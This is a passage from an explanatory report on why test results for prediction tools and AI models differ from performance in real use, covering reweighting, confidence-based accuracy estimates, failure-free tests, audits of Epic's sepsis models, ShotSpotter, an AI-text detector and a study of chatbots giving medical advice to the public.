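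The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as introductory texts usually do, but both can change with the population tested. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. One likely reason is that patients in a specialist clinic have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Suppose sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 95% at 2% prevalence. The test then flags 12 ill people and 49 healthy ones, for a predictive value of about 20%. That is slightly above the 14% in the table, but the test misses eight of the 20 ill people instead of four.

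The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses one AI model to grade another's responses. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity looks for dangerous advice in 1,000 responses, of which 20 contain some. It flags 114, so the raw count is nearly six times too high. A correction from medical statistics recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

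Here that gives (0.114 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a sample that people have also graded. It shows that the correction stays unbiased when the true rate differs between that sample and the test, while some popular alternatives do not. But the grader's sensitivity and specificity have to be the same in both, and for rare behaviour the estimates of them have to be very accurate. If the specificity is really 89% and the developer uses 90%, the corrected rate is 3.4% instead of 2%.

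### Reweighting the test

A developer that knows how the two populations differ can sometimes correct its score without testing anyone new. It counts a test case more heavily if such cases are more common in deployment than in the test, and less heavily if they are rarer. This method, *importance weighting*, has a short formula:

R_Q = E_P[(q(x) / p(x)) × loss]

R_Q is the average loss in deployment, where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. E_P is the average over the evaluation population. The weight, q(x) / p(x), is how common input x is in deployment divided by how common it is in the test.

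In the example, fluent speakers make up 90% of the test and 50% of deployment, so each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Everyone else gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20%, or about 11%, which is the true rate in deployment. The formula works under covariate shift, where the error rate within each group stays the same.

The method can help a lot when the weights are good. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) deliberately skewed a sample of 50 labelled images and computed a range that should have contained a model's true score 90% of the time. The range contained the true score about 50% of the time without weights and 91% of the time with them.

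The drawback is that a few heavily weighted cases may decide the result. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information. A common formula is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). If the test in the example had 1,000 people, 100 of them not fluent, its effective sample size after weighting would be 360. If only ten were not fluent, it would drop to about 40, because those ten people would account for half of the result.

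Small effective samples are a bigger problem with text. According to *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), they are common when each input has many features, and using fewer features can help. Almost every long prompt is unique, so a developer can't count how often each one occurs and has to group prompts by features such as language, topic and length. Coarse groups keep the effective sample large, but a group like "medical questions in Spanish" may contain easy questions in the test and hard ones in deployment.

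The developer also cannot calculate q(x) without knowing what people ask in deployment, though it doesn't need the correct answers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), for instance, measures shift by comparing 1,000 prompts from before deployment with 1,000 from after it. A developer whose customers have zero data retention has no post-deployment sample.

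A developer may need only a summary of deployment data to estimate how its test results apply there. Medical researchers often want to apply a trial's result to patients who weren't in it, and *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists methods that need individual records from the trial but only summary statistics on the other patients. Similarly, a clinic could send the developer of its assistant a table of percentages without sharing any messages. The table would have to show how often traits occur together, because if 30% of messages arrive at night and 20% come from people in pain, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to 20%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers also release scores weighted for a few standard settings. To do this for Chatbot Arena, where volunteers write prompts and vote on the responses,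 the publisher would need to know how the people in each setting differ from the volunteers.

Even a full set of prompts may leave out important facts about the people who wrote them. "Can I take two of these?" might come from a nurse or from a frightened teenager, and the safe response may differ. If the test had mostly nurses and deployment has mostly teenagers, weights calculated from the text won't correct for the difference. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) derives a limit on how large the resulting error could be. A hidden trait biases the estimate only if it both affects the model's errors and differs between the two populations, so the limit multiplies the strengths of those two links. The limit also grows when the visible text predicts errors poorly and when the weights are very uneven. The data can't show how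 strong the hidden links are, so the developer has to assume a plausible range, for example by supposing that a hidden trait matters about as much as a visible one.

Chatbots add another difficulty because what a user types next depends partly on what the model just said. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a developer can assign a probability to every possible input, but that this doesn't show future conversations will follow those probabilities.

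### Untested groups and worst cases

Weighting cannot correct a test score for people who had no chance of being in the test. If Welsh speakers send 5% of messages in deployment and none in the test, the formula for their weight divides by zero. Importance weighting therefore requires *overlap*, which means that any input that can occur in deployment must also have been possible in the test. Benchmarks often fail this requirement by design. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population of items their makers drew on.

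The developer can still calculate a range for the overall error rate. Suppose 10% of users are of a kind it never tested and the error rate for the rest is 2%. The tested users contribute 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. The untested users add nothing if the model is always right for them and ten percentage points if it is always wrong, so the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 11.8%. Testing more users of the same kinds would hardly narrow this range, but even a small test of the missing kind would. If the developer finds that the model errs for at most 30% of them, the upper end falls to 4.8%.

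Groups that were in the test can have high error rates too. A model with a 4% error rate overall could have a 20% error rate in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the test cases, if it makes no errors elsewhere. A subgroup's error rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the subgroup's share of the test. The same reasoning limits how much covariate shift can raise the error rate. If no kind of case is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the overall error rate can rise at most fivefold, from 4% to 20%.

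Errors are seldom so concentrated in one group, so this limit is usually too pessimistic. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a way to estimate a more realistic one. The tester picks traits that might matter, such as age and race, and fits a second model that predicts the error rate from them. The worst-case error for a fifth of the population is then the average error over the fifth with the highest predicted error, corrected for mistakes in the second model. The tester doesn't have to name the groups in advance, which helps because the worst-served people may share an unexpected combination of traits. For example, when a model predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, its errors varied sharply across combinations of age and race, in a way that neither trait showed alone. Testers can also set the highest error they would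 accept and find the smallest subgroup size for which the model's worst-case error stays within it. But the method covers only traits the tester recorded and people who were in the test.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and sees no dangerous response. The rate of dangerous responses could still be as high as 0.003%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Even if the test matched deployment perfectly, a service with a billion conversations could therefore have up to 30,000 dangerous ones.

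Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups but gives much weaker assurance. If 1,000 of the 100,000 test conversations were with children, the limit for children is 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A grader that misses half of the dangerous responses roughly doubles the limit.

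The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't. Testers may write a few thousand templates and vary the wording, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard adjustment that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, 100,000 prompts count as about 29,000 independent ones. The limit rises to about 0.01%, or 100,000 failures in a billion conversations. This adjustment is only approximate, and published results often lack the details needed to make it. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, said that four of 328 prompts produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points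 out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, which is what a user would care about.

Clean tests are still useful for checking for common failures. If a developer wants to know whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, seeing no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of 0.5% by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by only 1.3. Testers can try to estimate the rates of rarer failures by extrapolating from common ones, but this requires further assumptions.

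If a test samples the wrong population, finding no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. If a model gives dangerous advice in every Welsh conversation and the test has no Welsh, the developer will miss all of those failures however many prompts it runs. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. On a standard measure of shared wording, prompts within the sets scored about 0.18 against one another but only 0.06 against the real requests. This difference is partly intentional, because the sets imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. It is unclear whether the sets resemble real attacks, since Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

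### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Sometimes a developer or deployer has the inputs from deployment but no correct answers, perhaps because biopsy results take weeks. Researchers have several ways to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for every shift between test and deployment data, so each one relies on some assumption.

Many of the methods start from the model's confidence. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually gives a probability with each answer. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a model that is 85% confident on average is right 85% of the time. Modern models tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the probabilities until they match the model's accuracy on labelled test data. Developers need the adjusted probabilities to be accurate on unfamiliar inputs too, but they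 may not be.

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence*, which estimates accuracy as the share of cases where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model gets 90% of its labelled test cases right. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of the test cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 82% of cases in deployment exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. A hospital could count these cases on its own computers and send the developer only the percentage.

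Another approach is to train two copies of a model with different random settings and count how often they disagree. In favourable conditions, their disagreement rate is about the same as the error rate of a single copy. The agreement-on-the-line method uses a larger collection of models. The developer measures how often each pair agrees on the test inputs and on the deployment inputs, and plots one against the other. If the points form a straight line, the models' accuracies usually follow the same line, so the developer can estimate a model's deployment accuracy from its test score. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports this pattern for many neural networks but does not claim it is universal. The developer can at least check whether the agreement points form a line before relying on the method.

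| Method | Needed from deployment | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Inputs, or a detailed summary | Covariate shift, with overlap | New kinds of cases; hidden traits |
| Average confidence | Confidence scores | Confidence matches accuracy in deployment | The model is overconfident on unfamiliar cases |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of cases above the threshold | The threshold from the test still fits | New subgroups |
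| Disagreement of two copies | Both copies' answers | The copies disagree as often as one errs | The copies make the same mistakes |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Answers from many models | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | The points form no line |
| Correction for label shift | Share of cases the model flags | Sensitivity and specificity stay the same | Cases become milder or harder to spot |

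Garg and colleagues tested several of these methods on images and text. Thresholded confidence did best, and its estimates were typically within six percentage points of the true accuracy. On Amazon reviews, its average error was 1.6 points, compared with 17.9 for the disagreement method. But all the methods did much worse when the deployment data contained subgroups that were absent from training. On one set of pictures of living things, the average error of thresholded confidence rose from about 4 points to 11, and that of plain average confidence rose from 10 to 26. So the methods are least reliable when a product reaches a new kind of user, which a developer that can't see its users may not notice.

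A good estimate of accuracy may also be of little use, because at 2% prevalence a model that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusted confidence separately for each category, so that the common ones would not outweigh the rare ones. Across three image-classification tasks, this cut the average error in estimating accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points. For precision (positive predictive value), the error fell from 31 points to 27, which is still too large for a doctor to judge from the estimate whether most alarms are real.

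Some failures are easy to fix, but only with labels from the new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a small classifier that judges whether an AI model has watched enough of a video to answer a question about it. On a new set of videos, the classifier was right 14% of the time with its original cut-off and 87% of the time with a cut-off chosen for the new data. Temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting confidence, doesn't help because it makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme but leaves every case on the same side of the cut-off. The correction for label shift doesn't help either, because it starts from the share of cases the classifier flags, which the bad cut-off has distorted.

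Checking a modest number of real cases would resolve many of these doubts. If a deployer draws 200 cases at random from its own use and finds the model wrong in 22 of them, the error rate is 11%, give or take about four points. That range excludes the 3.8% error rate from the developer's test, and the deployer doesn't have to assume anything about what kind of shift occurred.

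## How have audited prediction tools performed where they were actually used?

A hospital can check the developer's figure against a sample of its own cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that US health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without doing so. But some have published audits, and one sepsis model now has several, covering two versions.

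Most of these audits report the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed a condition than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random scoring gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC doesn't fall just because a condition is rare, so a tool can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false.

### Epic's first sepsis model

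Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score passes a cut-off set by the hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 on records from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64.

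The best-known of those studies, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Alarms are most useful when doctors have been slow to act, and the model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

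Much of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis, although hospitals bill for it in different ways. Epic also counted each case as starting when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but Epic had measured how well the model predicted the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, while hospitals wanted to know about the cases clinicians might miss.

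In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing of predictions matters by scoring the same model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
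| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model uses antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise, and if the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the higher score counts as a correct prediction. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions made after such orders, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Part of this drop may have occurred because patient records contain less data early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model.

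A spokesperson for Epic told the trade publication Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. The model could benefit patients even if the audits are right, since an alert may speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering. But that benefit would depend on how hospitals use the alerts, and to check it a hospital would need to compare patients' outcomes with and without them.

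### The revised version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a more flexible model, addressed some of the criticisms, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version.

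| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

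The new version's AUC was within or above Epic's range at three of the four systems and just below it at Michigan. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

The other rows of the table are less reassuring. Between 74% and 87% of alarms were false, depending on the health system. A hospital that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 might catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, since Michigan had to lower the cut-off to 14 to catch 60%. The study also excluded some cases, mostly because Epic advises ignoring scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore never had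 a usable score. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis patients that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

All four systems had tuned the model before they switched it on, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from three hospitals near Boston, where the model ran untuned on 31,951 hospital stays without staff seeing the scores. The untuned model's AUC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range.

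But that figure counts each stay once. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Patients with sepsis typically stayed almost a week, but false alarms outside their eight-hour window did not count. The researchers therefore did a second analysis, testing hour by hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one.

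The fall was smaller elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted each prediction separately and looked 12 hours ahead. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, and the method probably explains some too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so a model could not raise its score just by predicting higher risk soon after patients arrive, when sepsis usually starts.

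Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it sounds so that staff don't start ignoring it, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell further, to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later correct one. A developer that tests only the scores won't find this problem, because it comes from a setting the hospital chooses.

The new version's measured accuracy still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most researchers use, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Under the definition most researchers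 use, the AUC did not fall when the team removed predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed those made after an order for a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. The new version therefore seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it may still rely on them somewhat.

These choices make it hard to compare sepsis tools from different studies. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the share of sepsis cases caught by automated alerts in emergency departments has ranged from 10% to 100% across studies, and the share of alerts that were correct has ranged from 5.8% to 54%.

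### Models moved from one hospital to another

Audits of a single product can't show whether its problems are typical. To look for a broader pattern, researchers have built simple models at one hospital and tested them at others. No hospital used these models on patients, but this approach lets researchers hold the outcome definition and sample size fixed.

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used records of 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital. They trained a model at each of the ten largest hospitals, using equal numbers of patients, and tested it on the other nine. Most of the 179 hospitals had too few patients for a model of their own, so the hospital-to-hospital comparison covers only those ten, although other papers sometimes cite it as a test at 179.

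AUC typically fell by only 0.018 when a model was used at a new hospital, and in many pairs of hospitals the model did better at the new hospital than at its original one. Some of this variation is noise, because each model's score at its original hospital came from only about 160 stays, few of which ended in death. But the AUC of the model from the largest hospital typically fell by 0.087 at other hospitals. The predicted risks transferred less well than the rankings. At new hospitals, the models tended to overestimate risk for high-risk patients and underestimate it for low-risk patients, which matters if a doctor acts on the percentage itself.

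Singh and colleagues also compared how often the models failed to flag patients of different races who died. The combined rate for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients differed from the rate for everyone else by about nine percentage points in a typical pair of hospitals, and either group could have the higher rate. When the researchers pooled hospitals by region and trained on 5,000 stays from each, the typical loss of AUC almost disappeared, the predicted risks became more accurate, and the racial difference shrank to about four points. The overall AUC did not show which models had large racial differences, so a hospital has to check for them separately.

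*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a newer comparison of two hospital datasets, found larger losses. Models that predicted death in intensive care lost 0.06 to 0.12 in AUC when trained on the first dataset and tested on the second.

A change in how data is collected can hurt a prediction tool's performance as much as a change of patients. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 15,685 people from a US survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests, then tested it on 1,285,783 people from a telephone survey. The AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717, and the share of flagged people who had diabetes fell from 43.8% to 22.3%.

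In the telephone survey, people counted as diabetic only if they said a doctor had diagnosed them, so correctly flagging someone with undiagnosed diabetes counted as a false alarm. The two surveys also seem to have measured exercise differently, since 25% of people in the first and 76% in the second counted as physically active. Exercise was one of the model's three most influential inputs. The model did worst for people aged 60 and over, with an AUC of 0.607, although they are among the most likely to have diabetes.

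The reported halving of the predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, doesn't fit the paper's other figures. With the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence that Pall and colleagues report, the predictive value should have been about 36% in the first survey and 24% in the second, a drop of a third. Most of this drop comes from prevalence, which fell from 18.5% to 13.3%. If the model had worked equally well in both surveys, the predictive value would still have fallen to about 28%.

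### A text detector and a gunshot detector

Similar gaps occur outside medicine. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is close to guessing if half of the texts are AI-written. According to the FTC, Workado told customers that it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from advertising accuracy figures without reliable evidence.

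Chicago's dispute over ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, was about how to measure its accuracy. The company behind it advertised 97% accuracy. In August 2021, the city's Office of Inspector General reviewed about 50,000 alerts and reported that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. The company relied largely on police departments to report mistakes, so an alert that led officers to an empty street counted as correct unless somebody complained. The Inspector General's figure may leave out real gunshots, because officers don't always find evidence of them.

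Suppose officers respond to 1,000 gunshot alerts, find evidence of a shooting after 100, report 30 as errors, and find nothing either way after the other 870. A supporter could call the system 97% accurate because only 30 alerts were reported as errors, while a critic could point out that only 10% led to evidence. We can't tell from either figure how many of the 870 were gunshots. Finding out would require testing the system with known sounds or investigating a sample of the unexplained alerts much more thoroughly than a patrol normally does.

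### Harder patients or a worse model

When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the developer can often reasonably reply that the new patients were harder to assess. In the Mass General Brigham study, the same Epic model had an AUC of 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people the emergency department examined and sent home, most of whom are fairly easy to tell from people with sepsis.

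Case mix probably also explains part of the difference between the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Michigan and Oregon, which had the lowest AUCs, contributed only large referral hospitals, whose patients stay longer and are more often already in hospital when sepsis begins. But case mix can't fully explain why Epic's first version performed poorly, because the second version did better on the same patients.

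Azizmalayeri and colleagues, whose Dutch heart-valve study came up in the previous section, propose a way to test this defence. They took the five hospitals with the most patients (10,693 in all), trained a model on four of them to predict death within 30 days, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been held out once. They then reweighted each held-out hospital's patients to resemble those at the other four and recalculated the error, to see whether this closed any gap between results at the training hospitals and the held-out one.

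Four of the five hospitals showed a gap on the ordinary test. Matching shrank or removed the gap at three of them. At the fourth, most of it remained, so differences in the patient traits that the hospitals had recorded could not explain most of the gap. One visible difference is that this hospital's surgeons reached the heart through an artery in the leg in 56% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% at the others.

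The team also measured how unfamiliar each patient was. They trained a small neural network to compress and rebuild the original hospitals' records. If the network rebuilds a patient's record badly, that patient is unlike those in the original records. At every hospital the model's errors were markedly larger for unfamiliar patients, and at three of the five, such patients made up a substantial share. Matching can therefore show that a model was not badly built even when it is unsafe for many of the new hospital's patients. The developer can send a hospital the trained network instead of the patient records, and the hospital can then measure similarity on its own computers.

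Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, question why anyone would test a model on people it was not meant for. Their example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Hearts restarted in 43.8% of the German cases but only 8.2% of those in a later Asian study, where researchers had to adjust the score's baseline. It would be unfair to call that a failure of the score. But it is hard to judge in advance whether two populations are similar enough. The score gave inaccurate risks for some groups of patients in two European studies where hearts restarted about as often as in Germany, yet its predictions were accurate in another European study where the rate was only 28%.

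### What an average of audits can show

The broadest count suggests that prediction tools get worse in use by less than these cases might imply. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 84 included a test at a hospital that had not supplied the original data. In those tests, the AUC was 0.037 lower on average. It fell by more than 0.05 for about half of the models, rose by more than 0.05 for roughly one in 18, and fell by 0.391 in the worst case.

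The average performance loss in published audits depends on which results people publish. An audit that finds a famous product failing at hundreds of hospitals makes news, while one that finds it working as advertised may never be written up. Suppose 100 hospitals test a tool, and its AUC falls by 0.15 at 20 of them and holds steady at the other 80, for a true average loss of 0.03. If half of the hospitals with bad results publish but only a tenth of those with good results do, readers see ten failures and eight successes, with an average loss of 0.083.

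Researchers who test their own model have the opposite incentive and may leave out a disappointing result from a second hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in the 84 studies they collected. But when they searched for later papers validating earlier models, they found none to add, so the studies are probably mostly developers' own tests. More than four in five used at least one of the same two public US datasets. The studies' average is a reasonable guide to how research models transfer between well-documented hospitals, but a weaker guide to commercial products or to hospitals that nobody has studied.

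A hospital shouldn't rely on an average, because even if the typical loss is 0.037, its own could be zero or ten times that.

### Testing again at every site

Youssef and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop treating a successful test somewhere else as proof that a model is safe for them. They propose *recurring local validation*, in which every site tests the model before using it and keeps testing it afterward. A hospital first runs the model on its past records. Next, it runs the model in "silent mode", in which the model scores current patients but the clinicians treating them don't see the scores. The hospital then compares the scores with what happened to those patients and, if necessary, tunes the model on its own data. After launch, it repeats the checks regularly because patients, equipment and treatment change.

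Youssef and colleagues mainly argue that many models take in facts about how a hospital works as well as facts about the patient's body. For example, hospitals differ in when they order a blood test and how fast the result comes back. They even suggest that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask how that was possible. Epic has moved in this direction, from one sepsis model for every customer to a version that each hospital can tune.

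Ning and colleagues agree about testing on local patients, but they often prefer that a hospital build a new model rather than adapt an existing one. In their cardiac-arrest example, a score developed from Asian data later outperformed the German one. Their advice is good for a country or a large hospital group but may be bad for a single hospital. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) found that one hospital needs a large sample before its own model performs nearly as well as a model trained on pooled data from other hospitals.

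Even testing a tool is hard for a small deployer, because it sees few cases. Two of the Mass General Brigham hospitals are critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, 102 of them by patients who had sepsis under the researchers' definition. A random sample of 200 visits, enough to estimate the chatbot-style error rate in the previous section, would have included about two sepsis cases.

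If the two hospitals had equal numbers of cases, each saw about 51. If the model caught 60% of a hospital's 51 cases, the true share is probably between 47% and 73%. The hospital would need about 370 cases to narrow this range to five points either way, which would take more than three years. By then its patients, or the model, might have changed. The work also takes staff time, because someone has to match the hospital's records to the model's inputs, settle on a definition of sepsis and read enough charts to confirm that the computer applies it correctly.

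Small hospitals have some ways around this. Youssef and colleagues point out that tuning can work with little data, citing a general model of patient deterioration that a hospital adapted to COVID-19 using records from the first few weeks of the pandemic. Hospitals can also each run the same analysis on their own patients and share only the results, as the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did. A group of rural hospitals could do this and pool their results, although the pooled figure would hide any hospital that differs from the rest.

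A small hospital can also start by measuring what share of alarms are right, since that takes the fewest patients. If staff review 100 alarms and find that 20 were right, the true share is probably between 12% and 28%. That is precise enough to decide whether the alarms are worth the interruption, and the review takes weeks instead of years. The hospital would still need pooled results to estimate how many cases the model missed.

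Repeated testing is also difficult at hospitals of every size because an alert changes what it is supposed to predict. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can help the patient meet the formal definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition, and a useful alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say that the field has no standard solution. They checked that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which is reassuring but can't rule out errors in both directions that cancel out. To get a clean measurement, a hospital has to test a tool silently before staff start seeing the scores. The four health systems could not test both versions this way because they already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not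 turn them off.

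## Why can a language model that passed its tests behave differently in use?

Unlike a sepsis model, which takes its inputs from hospital records, a language model depends on how well a person describes the problem. Its answer then helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. The company running the model can also change it after the tests, sometimes without telling anyone. Even a developer that can see how people use its model may measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

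### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots handle medical problems on their own and when a member of the public uses them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

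Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through one or two scenarios each, as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

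| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

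People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

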